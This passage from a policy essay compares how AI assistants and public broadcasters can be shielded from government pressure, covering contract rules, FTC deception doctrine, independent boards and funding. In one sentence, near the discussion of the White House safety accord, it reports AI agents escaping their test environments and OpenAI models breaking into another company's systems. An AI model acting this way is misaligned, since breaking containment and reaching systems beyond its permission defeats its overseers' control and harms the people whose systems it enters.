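| Department of Energy clause | May 2026 | No default preference for any party, ideology or viewpoint | Demand free changes, withhold payment, suspend functions, end the contract |
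| GSA clause | October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to be factual, accurate and objective | Test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use at any time |
| Pentagon guidance | October 2026 | The Unbiased AI Principles again, in adaptable templates | Enforce the terms that each contract sets |

One good argument for rules of this kind is that taxpayers of every opinion pay for a government department's assistant, so it should not campaign for a party. Another is that some of the disclosures would help reveal capture. Vought's memo lets agencies ask what a developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which could expose a concession to the Chinese or Turkish government. But the agencies that judge whether a model is neutral all answer to the president, who has strong views about which answers are biased.

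### Whether the contract rules reach the public

None of these documents applies to the ChatGPT or Gemini that people use at home. Vought's memo covers models that agencies buy and expressly excludes the regulation of other uses. The Department of Energy's clause covers systems provided under the contract, and GSA's applies only when the government is buying AI. A company could write a separate system prompt for its federal customers without changing the assistant everyone else uses. America.gov is a partial exception, because the public uses a model there that the government has chosen and configured.

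A company required to change the model it supplies to the government may prefer to change it for everyone. Adding a system prompt for government users costs almost nothing, but the Department of Energy can also require "additional training or tuning", and a separately trained model needs its own testing and updates. Suppose a separate government model would cost a company $30 million a year, while giving every user the government's preferred version would cost it $5 million in lost subscriptions. The company would save $25 million by changing everyone's assistant. The loss could well be that small, because few users would notice the change.

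Nobody has shown that a federal contract has changed the answers the public gets. Comparing public models from before and after the clauses took effect might reveal a shift, though companies change their models for many other reasons. A supplier that displeases the government can also lose more than the value of its contract, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed in 2026.

### Hidden steering as consumer deception

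The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could influence the versions of AI assistants that everyone uses. On 1 July 2026 it proposed to treat some political steering as deception. FTC (2026) says that a company may break the law if it distorts its system's output "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". The proposal stems from a December 2025 order in which Trump told the agency to explain how federal law applies when states make companies alter "truthful outputs". Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the order allowed 90 days, so the proposal was more than three months late. The commission approved the proposal by two votes to none, both from Republicans, as Trump had dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025.

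At the end of August, a month after comments closed, the official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final statement would not bind anyone as a regulation does, but companies would learn from it which conduct the agency intends to act against, and that may be enough to change how they train an assistant.

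Under existing law, a company deceives consumers if a claim or omission is likely to mislead people who act reasonably, and if it concerns something that matters to their choices. The FTC's argument can be put in three steps:

1. Developers build social or political aims into their assistants without telling users.
2. Users reasonably expect the most accurate and useful answer the system can give.
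3. Hiding the other aims therefore misleads users about something that matters to them.

Some evidence supports the claim that developers build in such aims. In February 2024, Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The FTC's evidence is weaker. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the agency's main evidence of deliberate distortion is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, notes that the agency expects better evidence from advertisers.

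Critics also argue that all post-training involves value choices, so a developer has no purely factual version of an assistant to depart from (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). This is true of tone and emphasis, but some departures are distortions under any reasonable set of values, such as an instruction to leave out the auditor's report on hospital waits.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose a bank has spent years refusing reliable borrowers from one district. A model trained on the bank's decisions will underrate the district's residents, and correcting this will improve its predictions of who repays. If the developer instead equalizes approval rates across districts regardless of repayment rates,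 the predictions may get worse. The FTC would have to find out which kind of correction a company had made.

The FTC relies on advertising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to show that users expect accuracy, citing slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It adds that more than 90% of the time, users accept answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that the law treats most such slogans as puffery, which no reasonable person takes literally. The agency's earlier AI cases concerned testable claims, such as a company's promise that its product could do a lawyer's work.

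Sayyed also objects, more convincingly, that relying on an answer does not reveal what someone believes about how the developer trained the model. A user who never checks an answer may still assume that the assistant weighs accuracy against safety, legality and politeness. The FTC concedes that assistants often pursue several aims at once and that consumers often expect this. When an implied claim is not obvious from an advertisement, the agency normally needs surveys or similar evidence of how people understood it. It could commission such a survey for each company, so this is more a gap in the evidence than a fatal flaw.

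The claim that concealment misleads has the most support in existing law. Steering can be deceptive whatever the company's motive, even if it meant well or wanted to obey a state law. A sentence deep in the terms of service does not correct a false impression. Sayyed agrees with all of this and with the FTC's decision to exclude hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because of their technical limits.

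Sayyed argues that we shouldn't assume hidden aims matter to consumers, particularly if they affect only a few answers on disputed subjects. Assistants are cheap and often used, and the agency usually expects dissatisfied customers of such products to switch. But that reasoning works poorly when an assistant leaves something out, because users seldom notice.

The proposal is also one-sided. Its examples of improper aims include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts some refusals and limits on cybersecurity help. An unexplained safety refusal frustrates a user's request just as a hidden political aim does. Consumers may well expect safety refusals but not hidden political aims, but the FTC would need to show that. A neutral version would also have covered the May 2025 incident in which an instruction in Grok's system prompt made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa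 in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

The main objection is that the FTC would have to decide what is true. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". To find that a company suppressed accuracy, the agency must first say what the accurate answer was. This is easy for the boiling point of water but much harder for the causes of a war, and there is no accurate answer to whether someone should leave a marriage. If an assistant answers that no widespread fraud changed the 2020 election, an agency led by the president's appointees could call that accurate or ideological. A company that expects an investigation may change the answer in advance.

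Sayyed proposes limiting the rule to checkable facts about the system, such as whether it consulted the sources it claimed to use or followed its stated instructions. The FTC could then compare a company's promises with its conduct without needing an official view of history. Such a rule would help against capture if a company advertised independence while following a ministry's secret instructions about hospital waits. It would not catch a company that promised nothing, and it would still depend on the agency pursuing the president's friends as readily as critics.

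The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would also give the federal government a way to weaken state laws. It singles out Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent discrimination by automated systems, and argues that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict with it. Yet it also allows that a company might avoid deception by telling users clearly what its model prioritises. Sayyed observes that a company could then obey Colorado's law and disclose that it had done so, which leaves no conflict. Separately, both governments' rules could fail if a court treated an assistant's answers as protected speech.

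### Permits, export licences and voluntary promises

A government can also influence an assistant through decisions that have nothing to do with its answers. On the day Trump signed the order on "woke AI", he signed two others, one to speed up permits for large data centres and one to promote exports of American AI. None of the orders makes permits depend on an assistant's politics, but a company that needs federal contracts, permits and export support from the same administration may not treat those decisions as separate.

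Government decisions such as approving a power supply or settling an investigation lower what Besley and Prat call the transaction cost of capture, because they may be worth billions to a company while costing officials nothing. Large AI developers need more of these approvals than newspapers do.

Officials can bargain for unusual concessions when they grant export licences. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. Neither company runs a popular assistant, and the deal concerned money, but an administration that can attach such a condition to a licence could attach other kinds in private.

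Testing before release gives officials another chance to cause delay. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the White House met with several companies to review a framework for vetting models before release, and that it planned to keep the details from the public. Participation is voluntary. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published test for help with weapons would be easier to evade. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from noticing if someone added political questions, although there is no evidence that anyone has.

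On 29 September 2026, the day America.gov launched, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, outside evaluations and a board-level committee to review progress. The reported terms deal with safety, not political answers. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

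The FTC may be able to enforce the accord anyway. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* argues that the agency can act against companies that fail to keep such public commitments. Reports the same week confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, over safety controls, consumer data and incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so the agency had a strong non-political reason to investigate. But the accord is vague enough for officials to disagree in good faith about whether a company has kept it, which gives them considerable freedom to choose whom to pursue and when to stop.

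## Independent boards

An official who wants friendlier coverage from a broadcaster or friendlier answers from an AI assistant needs someone inside the organization to order the change, usually the chief executive. If only the board can hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the government can neither appoint nor remove board members, the chief executive can refuse a minister's request and keep the job. This protection fails once the government controls the board, as happened with Hungary's Media Council despite the law's many guarantees.

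### Does legal protection work?

The political scientist Chris Hanretty tested whether formal independence leads to de facto independence. Nobody can follow the daily decisions of every journalist at 36 broadcasters, so Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, used the careers of chief executives as a stand-in. Economists had developed the method for central banks. It combines two numbers. The turnover rate (TOR) is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. Vulnerability (VUL) is the share of changes of government that a change of chief executive followed within six months. The independence score is then

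*I* = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

If a broadcaster's chief executives stay five years on average, its TOR is 0.2. If four out of ten changes of government brought in a new chief executive, its VUL is 0.4. With both values, the broadcaster scores 0.7.

Switzerland's broadcaster scored highest, at 0.96. The BBC scored 0.89, Poland's broadcaster 0.75, Italy's Rai 0.42 for 1993 to 2004, and Hungary's broadcaster 0.36, even before Orbán returned to power in 2010. In an earlier comparison, Hanretty (2006) found that directors-general lasted almost ten years on average in Norway and less than three in Italy and Poland. Polls gave a similar ranking. In one, 42% of respondents thought the BBC was independent of the government, while in an older Italian poll only about 4% placed Rai outside politics.

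Hanretty also scored each broadcaster's legal protection from 0 to 1, based on rules on matters such as appointments, terms, dismissal and funding. Better protected broadcasters were more independent in practice, after accounting for how many newspapers people in each country bought. The theory is that a large press develops professional rules for journalists, and politicians gain less by interfering with journalists who follow them. Legal protection and newspaper sales, together with an adjustment for formerly communist countries, explained just over half of the differences in independence between broadcasters.

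The law has a moderate effect. Legal protection ranged from 0.15 to 0.82, and the model predicts a difference in independence of about 0.28 between those extremes, roughly the gap between Spain's broadcaster and Austria's. The coefficient is 0.41, so going from no protection to full protection would raise independence by less than half the scale. Hanretty's text describes a larger rise than this, from negligible to almost total independence.

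The correlation may also arise because politicians who respect a broadcaster both write protective laws and leave it alone. Hanretty replies that most changes in the law had made interference harder, so politicians were not simply rewriting the rules whenever they wanted control. Hungary and Poland have since been clear exceptions. The statistics also can't show which rule matters most, because broadcasters with well-protected appointments were nearly always well protected against other kinds of pressure too.

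A long-serving chief executive may be obedient, and political pressure may fall on someone else. ZDF, one of Germany's national public broadcasters, scored 0.91, among the highest in the study. Bron, of the Institute of European Media Law, reported that in November 2009 ZDF's conservative-dominated Administrative Council refused to renew the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The director-general, who had wanted to keep Brender, stayed in office, so the refusal would not have changed ZDF's score under Hanretty's formula.

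### Who appoints the members

The Brender affair led two German states to challenge the treaty that set up ZDF. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) found that 34 of the 77 members of the Television Council, about 44%, were part of the state or close to it, as were six of the 14 members of the smaller Administrative Council. The court ruled that such members may fill at most a third of the seats on either council, or on any committee that prepares its decisions.

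A person counts as "close to the state" if they hold political power or compete for it. This includes ministers, members of parliament, mayors and anyone a political party sends to the board. Judges and university representatives don't count, although the state pays them, because they are not usually competing for office. Heads of government had been choosing many of the supposedly independent members, so the court ruled that the executive may not have a controlling influence over who fills those seats. It also barred leading party officials from holding them.

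The one-third limit matters because it stops state-linked members from blocking a candidate for ZDF's director-general on their own. Electing a director-general takes three fifths of the Television Council. When the council had 77 members, that meant 47 votes, so any 31 members could block a candidate, and the state-linked group had 34. After the judgment the council shrank to 60 members, as Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* notes. Twenty of them are now state-linked, fewer than the 25 needed to block a candidate.

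One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the judgment did not go nearly far enough. He said all but one of the Television Council's members belonged to one of two political "circles of friends", which settled most questions before the official meetings. Even members from churches, unions and charities joined, he said, because those who stayed out had no influence. Paulus wanted to keep members of governments off the councils almost entirely, as most of Germany's regional broadcasters already did. The majority answered that a council with fewer politicians would no longer divide automatically along party lines. Neither side could prove its prediction, but where such circles exist, a count of official seats understates political influence.

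The BBC's charter gives its board up to 14 members. The government chooses the chair and has the main say over four members for the nations of the United Kingdom. Together these five make up 36% of the board, slightly above the German limit. The BBC appoints the other nine. While ministers were drawing up this system, openDemocracy warned that it threatened the BBC's editorial autonomy. The first serious scandal concerned the appointment of the chair, Richard Sharp, who resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not properly disclosed his part in helping Prime Minister Boris Johnson obtain a loan while Sharp was applying for the post. Nobody showed that Sharp had changed any coverage, but viewers had reason to wonder whether he had.

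### What majority the board needs

A high voting threshold protects a board only if no single party can reach it and the threshold itself is hard to change. In 2006 Spain's government passed a reform that gave its public broadcaster, RTVE, a board of twelve with six-year terms, elected by two thirds of parliament. Hanretty expected RTVE's independence score to rise from 0.49 to 0.78. By the model's coefficient, the better law accounted for only about 0.12 of that rise. The rest came from assuming that RTVE, which had been less independent than expected from its old law, would catch up with the average. In April 2012 a new government changed the law by decree so that an absolute majority was enough if the two-thirds vote failed. The government had an absolute majority, and RTVE soon had a new head.

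In August 2025, South Korea's parliament rewrote the laws on three public broadcasters. By custom, the governing side had picked seven of the eleven directors of KBS, the largest of the three. The new KBS board has 15 seats. Parties in parliament nominate six directors. Staff, viewers' representatives, academic societies and lawyers' groups nominate the other nine. A panel of at least 100 citizens proposes candidates for president of KBS, and the board needs a three-fifths majority, or nine votes, to choose one. Party nominees hold 40% of the seats, more than the German court would allow, but they would need one more vote to block a candidate.

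The conservative opposition objected that unions friendly to the governing Democratic Party would fill the staff seats and influence others. The worry is reasonable because a sympathetic union's nominees can serve a party as reliably as its own members, and the German judgment's rules on personal ties to parties were written for such cases. The reform also ended sitting directors' terms early and allowed three months to install the new boards. That deadline was missed in November 2025 because the new regulator that had to write the detailed rules was not yet operating.

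### Terms and removal

Suppose a country creates a twelve-member board to supervise a public AI assistant. Members serve six-year terms, and two terms end each year. A government that starts with no allies on the board and fills every vacancy with loyalists holds six seats after three years and eight after four. Eight seats are two thirds of the board, so a two-thirds voting rule would no longer restrain the government. Limiting its appointees to one third of the board would hold it to four seats for as long as it stayed in power.

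| Rules for a board of twelve | Government's seats after one year | After four years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government can replace members at will | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Six-year terms, two ending each year | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| The same, with a one-third ceiling | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Twelve-year terms, one ending each year | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Staggered terms therefore protect a board from a government that lasts one term, but only delay capture by one that wins re-election. Very long terms delay capture further, but they also keep a defeated party's appointees in office, as in Hungary. The ceiling works better than either, provided that the government really cannot control the other eight seats.

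None of these calculations holds if a government can remove members before their terms end. The Federal Constitutional Court objected that the bodies that sent some members to ZDF's councils could recall them without giving a reason, and required that members be dismissed only for important reasons. Courts also have to enforce such a rule quickly. In the summer of 2023, South Korea's government removed two KBS directors, including the chair, Nam Young-jin, and the chair of the foundation that controls another broadcaster, MBC. A Seoul court suspended the foundation chair's dismissal within weeks, and the foundation's board kept its existing majority, but the court declined to suspend Nam's dismissal. The replacements gave the government's side six of the eleven KBS seats, and the board dismissed the president of KBS that September. Nam later won in court, long after the board had installed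 a new president.

### Poland's two takeovers

A government can also take away a board's powers without replacing its members. Poland's constitution protects a National Broadcasting Council, which used to select the supervisory boards of public television and radio. At the end of 2015, a parliament controlled by the Law and Justice party ended the terms of the broadcasters' managers and let the treasury minister name new ones. The council kept its members but no longer had any say in who ran the broadcasters. In January 2016, Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, became head of TVP, the public television company.

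A second law that summer transferred the appointments to a new five-member National Media Council. The lower house of parliament elected three members, and the president chose two from candidates the opposition put forward, so the opposition's members could always be outvoted. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that the constitution did not allow the government to bypass the older council, but the government kept the arrangement. Observers of the 2020 presidential election concluded that TVP had acted as a campaign vehicle for the incumbent, Andrzej Duda.

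Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December 2023 after promising to end this. The National Media Council's members had terms running to 2028, and Duda could veto any new law, so the culture minister used the state's rights as TVP's only shareholder to dismiss its management and supervisory board on 19 December. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day. When Duda vetoed money for public media, the minister put TVP into liquidation, a procedure meant for winding up companies, which allowed a liquidator to run it without the council. TVP was still formally in liquidation more than a year later.

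Supporters argued that no lawful route was open and that the council itself was based on a law the Tribunal had condemned. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had criticised the first takeover, had serious doubts about the legal basis of the second. The supporters have a point about the lack of alternatives, but ministers in any future government can use the same shareholder's rights, even if news bulletins improve in the meantime. A law to protect a state-owned broadcaster, or a state-owned AI company, has to restrict what the state may do as owner as well as regulator.

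### Boards at AI companies

The leading American AI companies are private, and no government has a formal right to appoint members of the bodies that oversee them. A harder test for these boards would be stopping a chief executive who had decided to give in to government pressure.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep profit from overriding the company's public purpose. Anthropic says the Trust has five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public offering, the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but has no vote on most other stockholder matters. On those matters, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that several of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares in November alongside the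 public, but strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock.

Existing trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of a recent appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the agreement governing the Trust was not public in October 2026, so outsiders had to rely on the company's summaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concludes that the company had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders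 and employees together overrule the Trust.

The founders' votes may protect Anthropic from a government better than the Trust does. A president's allies could buy every share on the stock market and still not control the company. VKontakte's founder had no such protection when two co-founders sold their shares. But because the founders hold these votes, an official would know exactly which seven people to pressure. The trustees have no direct authority over training, instructions or filters. They could respond to a changed system prompt by replacing directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but they would first have to learn of the change, and replacing people would take weeks.

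The Trust's choice of directors would pass the test in Germany's ZDF judgment, though one appointment comes close to failing. The Trust appointed Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff during Trump's first term, to the board. Former officials do not count as state-linked under the judgment, but the court suggested that legislators might make them wait before taking an independent seat.

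The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation's safety and security committee has been able to hold back a model's release. This gives it more direct authority over models than Anthropic's trustees have, but that authority concerns dangers such as cyberattacks, and the committee is not required to examine how a model answers questions about the government.

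OpenAI's history also shows how far a board's formal power can differ from its actual power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and five days later Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. Fortune (2026) quotes the law professor Jesse Fried as arguing that today's directors are no more constrained on paper than those of 2023. But it also notes that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If the Foundation overruled the company's board, nearly all of its directors would therefore be overruling a board on which they serve.

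Meta's Oversight Board has the best protection for its members. Trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can ignore recommendations about general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. The board could publish its test of how ten AI models, including one of Meta's, treated criticism of governments, but it has no binding authority over Meta's AI assistant and could not order Meta to change an answer.

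| Body | Who chooses its members | Who can remove or overrule them | Power over how the model behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with the company | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | Indirect, by electing and removing most directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | Its own directors | Elects and removes the company's directors; a committee can stop a release on safety grounds |
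| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, now mainly the board and its trustees | Trustees, but not because of a decision | None that binds Meta; its rulings cover posts |

A government order to soften an assistant's answers about hospital waiting times would not normally come before any of these bodies. A company could easily change that by requiring its managers to report every government request about political answers to the board, and by letting the board veto changes made in response. Directors of an AI company need a right to this information because they are less likely to notice a change themselves than a broadcaster's board members, who can see a new editorial line in its programmes.

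### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could instead create a federal board to protect assistants from political pressure. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has made that much harder. Since 1935 the court had allowed Congress to bar the president from dismissing the heads of some agencies without a cause such as neglect of duty. Trump claimed no such cause when he dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June the court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled the 1935 precedent, holding that officials who use executive power must be removable by the president at will. Two days later the FTC's remaining Republicans issued their proposal on political steering by AI companies.

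In the court's view, an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or takes them to court. A federal board that could fine an AI company for giving in to a minister would do at least one of these. The board would therefore belong in the first row of the table above, and the president would control all twelve seats from the first day, whatever terms and grounds for dismissal the statute set.

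A board without such powers might still be protected. The court did not decide whether Congress can protect the members of bodies that use no executive power, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day because of the central bank's distinct history. A board that only tested assistants and published the results would have a decent argument for protection, but the argument would be much weaker if the board could force companies to hand over their system prompts. Congress therefore has to choose between giving a board the power to compel AI companies and protecting its members from dismissal by the president.

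Procedural rules offer partial protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough that at least one member from the other party must agree. If the FTC had needed three commissioners to act, two could not have issued the July proposal. But a president who wants no oversight can respond by leaving seats empty so that the board cannot meet. The ruling does not apply to state boards or the boards of private companies.

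### The objection that such boards answer to nobody

The justices in the majority argued that presidential control is democratic because voters can punish a president but not a commissioner. They added that officials outside the president's control often end up serving Congress instead. Fried makes a similar complaint about companies. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept an independent board when Unilever bought it in 2000. The board's members proved very hard to remove, and they later fought Unilever in court over Ben & Jerry's business in Israel. Fried advises judging a governance arrangement over decades and imagining successors "who are not as congenial" as the present members.

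This objection is strongest against boards that pick their own successors and work in private, which describes Anthropic's trustees fairly well. An unaccountable board with power over political answers could slant them for its own reasons, leaving users no better off than under a minister. The objection is much weaker against the kind of board the German court required. Parliaments write that board's rules, many different groups nominate its members, and members can lose their seats for serious misconduct. The court also required timely access to minutes or to substantial information about the councils' discussions and decisions, although three of the eight judges did not think the constitution required such rules.

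Limiting a board's powers reduces the risk further. A board that can veto changes made at an official's request, but can't write answers or order changes itself, has little opportunity to impose its politics. At worst, it could wrongly block a correction, such as a fix to a false claim about a minister. The company could then publish the board's reasons, and the minister could still sue.

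## Protecting funding from political control

A government can use funding to put pressure on a provider even if no minister can dismiss its board. If a minister decides each year how much money a broadcaster gets, its editors have a reason to soften a story about hospital waiting times, even if nobody asks them to. Funding insulation means rules that stop a government from raising or cutting a provider's income in response to what the provider says. How well these rules work depends on who sets the amount, how long the decision lasts, and what grounds are accepted for changing it.

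### The British licence fee

British households must buy a licence to watch live television or the BBC's online service, and the money pays for most of the BBC's work in the UK. Ministers set the price, so the fee is less independent of politics than it looks when viewers pay it directly. They usually set it for several years at a time in private talks with the BBC, and can take almost anything into account. *Better protecting BBC financial independence*, a 2015 study, called the process ad hoc and criticised the lack of parliamentary oversight and public consultation.

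In 2010 ministers froze the licence fee for six years and told the BBC to pay for the World Service, its international arm, which the Foreign Office had funded until then. In 2015 they handed it the cost of free licences for people over 75. In January 2022 they froze the fee for another two years and promised that it would then rise with inflation for four years. Less than two years into that six-year settlement, they chose a lower measure of inflation for the first rise, so the fee went up by 6.7% instead of about 9%.

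Nobody has shown that ministers made any of these decisions to punish the BBC for its reporting, and each had an ordinary explanation, such as public debt or household bills. But a punitive settlement would look much the same from outside, and BBC managers know that the ministers their journalists report on will decide the next budget. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Catherine Johnson* recommended to MPs that an independent body set the licence fee, and noted that fewer than half of respondents in a recent BBC survey thought the broadcaster was independent.

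Ministers could adopt that idea now, because they are writing the charter that will govern the BBC from 2028. UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) warns of managed decline as fewer people pay the licence fee. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the government had not decided how to reform the fee (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). But according to Seenit's *BBC Charter Review 2026*, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, has already said that ministers will keep renegotiating the BBC's funding periodically. Whatever replaces the licence fee will therefore probably keep its main weakness.

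### Germany's expert commission

German households pay a monthly contribution, currently €18.36, which three groups help set. The broadcasters first report how much money they need for the programmes they plan. A commission of independent experts (KEF) then checks whether those programmes fall within the broadcasters' legal remit and whether the sums are accurate and economical. KEF may not judge the quality of the programmes. Finally, the 16 states set the contribution based on KEF's figure, and all 16 state parliaments must approve any change.

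In 2020 KEF recommended raising the fee from €17.50 to €18.36. Fifteen states approved the rise, but Saxony-Anhalt did not, which was enough to stop it. The broadcasters complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in their favour. According to the court's *Successful constitutional complaints regarding the First Amended State Media Treaty* (2021), the states may depart from KEF's figure only if they all agree and give reasons that others can verify. The burden on households can be such a reason, but dislike of the programmes or a wish to reform the broadcasters cannot. Saxony-Anhalt had argued that it had sought structural reforms for years without success, and the court replied that a state may not pursue them through the fee.

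The court also put the higher contribution into effect itself from 20 July 2021, and held that the broadcasters were generally entitled to compensation for the months they had gone without it.

Verfassungsblog's *Eine Collage der Selbstreferenzialität* (2021) accepted that the result followed from the court's earlier decisions, but objected that the court had done nothing to develop the legislature's role in shaping public broadcasting. The objection is fair, since nearly every household has to pay the charge. But parliaments can also lower the charge by narrowing the broadcasters' remit through ordinary law. The states passed a reform treaty of this kind, which took effect in December 2025, and KEF expects it to save significant money only from 2029.

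The ruling did not stop the states from refusing again. In 2024 KEF recommended €18.94 from January 2025, and this time several states objected, as *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz* (Jäckel, 2026) recounts. They cited the broadcasters' large reserves and the coming reforms, according to *KEF recommends significantly lower licence fee increase* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026). The court had rejected an argument much like the one about reforms in 2021. The argument about reserves is more reasonable, and it gained some force in February 2026, when KEF lowered its recommendation to €18.64 from 2027.

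KEF (2026) answered that its two forecasts of need and income differed by less than 1%. The main change was that more people were paying. If the states had approved the original figure, the surplus would have gone into a reserve and held down the contribution after 2028. KEF also complained that nobody had given verifiable reasons for ignoring its advice.

The broadcasters went back to court in November 2024 and are still waiting for a ruling. SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026) reports that the court has postponed it for a second time, to early 2027, and that the contribution will stay at €18.36 over the new year. The states have discussed letting an increase take effect unless enough of them object, but some states blocked that too.

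Germany's broadcasters have therefore spent two years without money that KEF said they needed, despite a constitutional right to adequate funding. The shortfall is small, however, because €18.36 is 97% of the contribution KEF originally recommended. When the states cannot agree, the old contribution continues, so a single state that supports the broadcasters could also block a cut.

### The end of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

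American public broadcasting had no such fallback. In 1967 Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private nonprofit that passed federal money to stations so that politicians would not choose the recipients. From the mid-1970s Congress approved the money two years ahead, so a dispute over current programmes could affect only later budgets, and tempers might have cooled by then.

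In May 2025 President Trump accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias and ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to stop funding them. NPR challenged the order in court. That summer Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting through fiscal year 2027. The vote was largely along party lines, according to Michigan Public's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting says it's shutting down* (2025). Congress could withdraw the money more easily than it had granted it, because ordinary spending bills usually need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, while a law that cancels spending at the president's request needs only a simple majority.

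CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) traces the cut to Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's plan for a new administration. If so, the decision came more from a settled view of the networks than from any particular broadcast. Advance funding protects against a politician's passing anger, but much less against a party that has wanted the same cut for years.

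CPB's money ran out on 30 September 2025, and most of its roughly 100 employees lost their jobs. The board voted unanimously on 10 December to dissolve the corporation and announced this on 5 January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2026). The board could have kept CPB dormant instead, according to MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026). The directors feared that politicians might misuse a dormant body. This fear was reasonable because the president nominates CPB's directors.

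More than 70% of the federal money had gone to over 1,500 local stations, and many rural ones depended heavily on it, according to Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding*. KYUK, which serves a remote part of western Alaska, had received about 70% of its income from federal funding. Arkansas's public television network voted in December 2025 to leave PBS because it could no longer afford the dues.

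Current's *Why public funding still matters for journalism in a democracy* acknowledges that small donors and large foundations gave more after the cut. It also cites Vivian Schiller, a former head of NPR, who thinks journalism should never have taken federal money. Schiller has a point, because a government can't threaten to withdraw funding it no longer provides. But donations are easiest to raise where people have money, so this kind of independence is easier to achieve in Boston than in rural Alaska.

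| Country | Who sets the amount | How long it lasts | Permitted grounds for change | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministers | Several years, but ministers have changed it early | Almost any | The old fee continues |
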